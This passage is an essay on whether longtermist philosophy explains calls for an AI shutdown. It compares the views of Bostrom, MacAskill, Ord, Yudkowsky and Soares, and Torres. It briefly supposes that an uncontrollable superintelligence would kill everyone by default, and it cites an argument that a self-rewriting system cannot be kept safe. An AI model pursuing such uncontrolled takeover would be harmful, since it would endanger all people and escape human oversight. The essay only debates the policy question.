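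A critic could reply that Bostrom still had the distant future in mind and chose a low threshold to persuade people who don't share his philosophy. That may be true, but neither the paper's argument nor the main objections to it depend on concern for the distant future. For example, a government that watched everybody all the time would be dangerous whether it was trying to protect a billion people now or generations far in the future.

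The paper isn't a call to halt AI either. Bostrom thinks giving up technological development in general looks very unpromising, partly because it would be costly and hard to enforce.

### Where longtermists stand on a shutdown

Few of longtermism's leading philosophers are among the main supporters of an AI shutdown, which suggests that longtermism doesn't naturally lead to demanding one. MacAskill reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025 and found it disappointing. He thought several of its central arguments were weak and didn't think its proposal was good. Bostrom considers an international prohibition risky because it might become permanent or help to create a totalitarian world government. Ord's recommendations in *The Precipice* range from safety research to treaties and stronger international institutions, but don't include a shutdown of AI.

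Effective altruists outside philosophy are divided too. Soon after the TIME essay, a writer on their forum argued that threats wouldn't work against a nuclear power that had already ignored every other kind of pressure. The writer added that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI could instead spend billions or even trillions of dollars on making AI safe. Zach Robinson, who led the Centre for Effective Altruism when the book appeared, publicly criticised it. One reader took him to mean that superintelligence built with present methods probably wouldn't kill everyone.

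Some people who care a great deal about the future, such as Habryka, support a halt or a long slowdown. But the people who talk most about a glorious future are hard to place in one camp, since they include the OpenAI employee who promised to fight any permanent pause for the sake of a galaxy full of superintelligences.

The disagreement between MacAskill and Yudkowsky doesn't rule out longtermist influence, because they might give future people the same weight and disagree only about the danger. This is a good reply, and the critics' best. But critics who make it also concede that forecasts of the danger explain most of the difference between people who want a shutdown and people who don't.

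The longtermists' reluctance is still surprising. If everyone who might ever live counts equally, even a very small cut in the risk from AI can justify a year's delay. A longtermist who accepts this and still opposes a halt must think that a halt would barely reduce the risk, that it would create other risks, or that such calculations shouldn't guide policy. The second reason includes Bostrom's fear that a halt could become permanent. A permanent halt would matter to anyone who hoped for better medicine, but it would matter much more to someone who expects superintelligence to make trillions of future lives possible.

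### A critic who wants a longer halt

Torres supports a permanent ban on superintelligence. In the review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Torres agrees with them that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone by default, but doubts that anyone is close to building one. Torres also rejects their belief that researchers could eventually learn to control it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares looking for a system that stays safe while endlessly rewriting itself to looking for a perpetual motion machine, and Torres finds the comparison convincing.

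Brennan reasonably asks how Torres would enforce a permanent worldwide ban without threatening military force against countries that broke it. Such a ban would need enforcement for longer than any temporary one, and Torres doesn't explain who would provide it. It would seem optimistic for Torres to hope that nobody would want to build superintelligence once people had given up the ideologies behind it, given how much money and military power a country might expect to gain.

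Torres does care about future people. In the essay against longtermism, Torres urges readers to "care about the long term but reject the ideology of longtermism", and the review's reasons for a ban include the well-being of future humans and other animals, and love of humanity and the planet. Torres rejects the idea that the number of possible future people makes their existence more important than everything else, but someone can reject that idea and still want AI stopped forever.

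Yudkowsky and Soares want a shorter ban than Torres does. In 2024 MIRI wrote that it would be "tragic" if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems, because so much potential would be wasted. Torres quotes this as proof of a hidden longtermist motive, and it may well reveal one. But such a motive explains why MIRI would eventually lift the ban, not why it wants one now.
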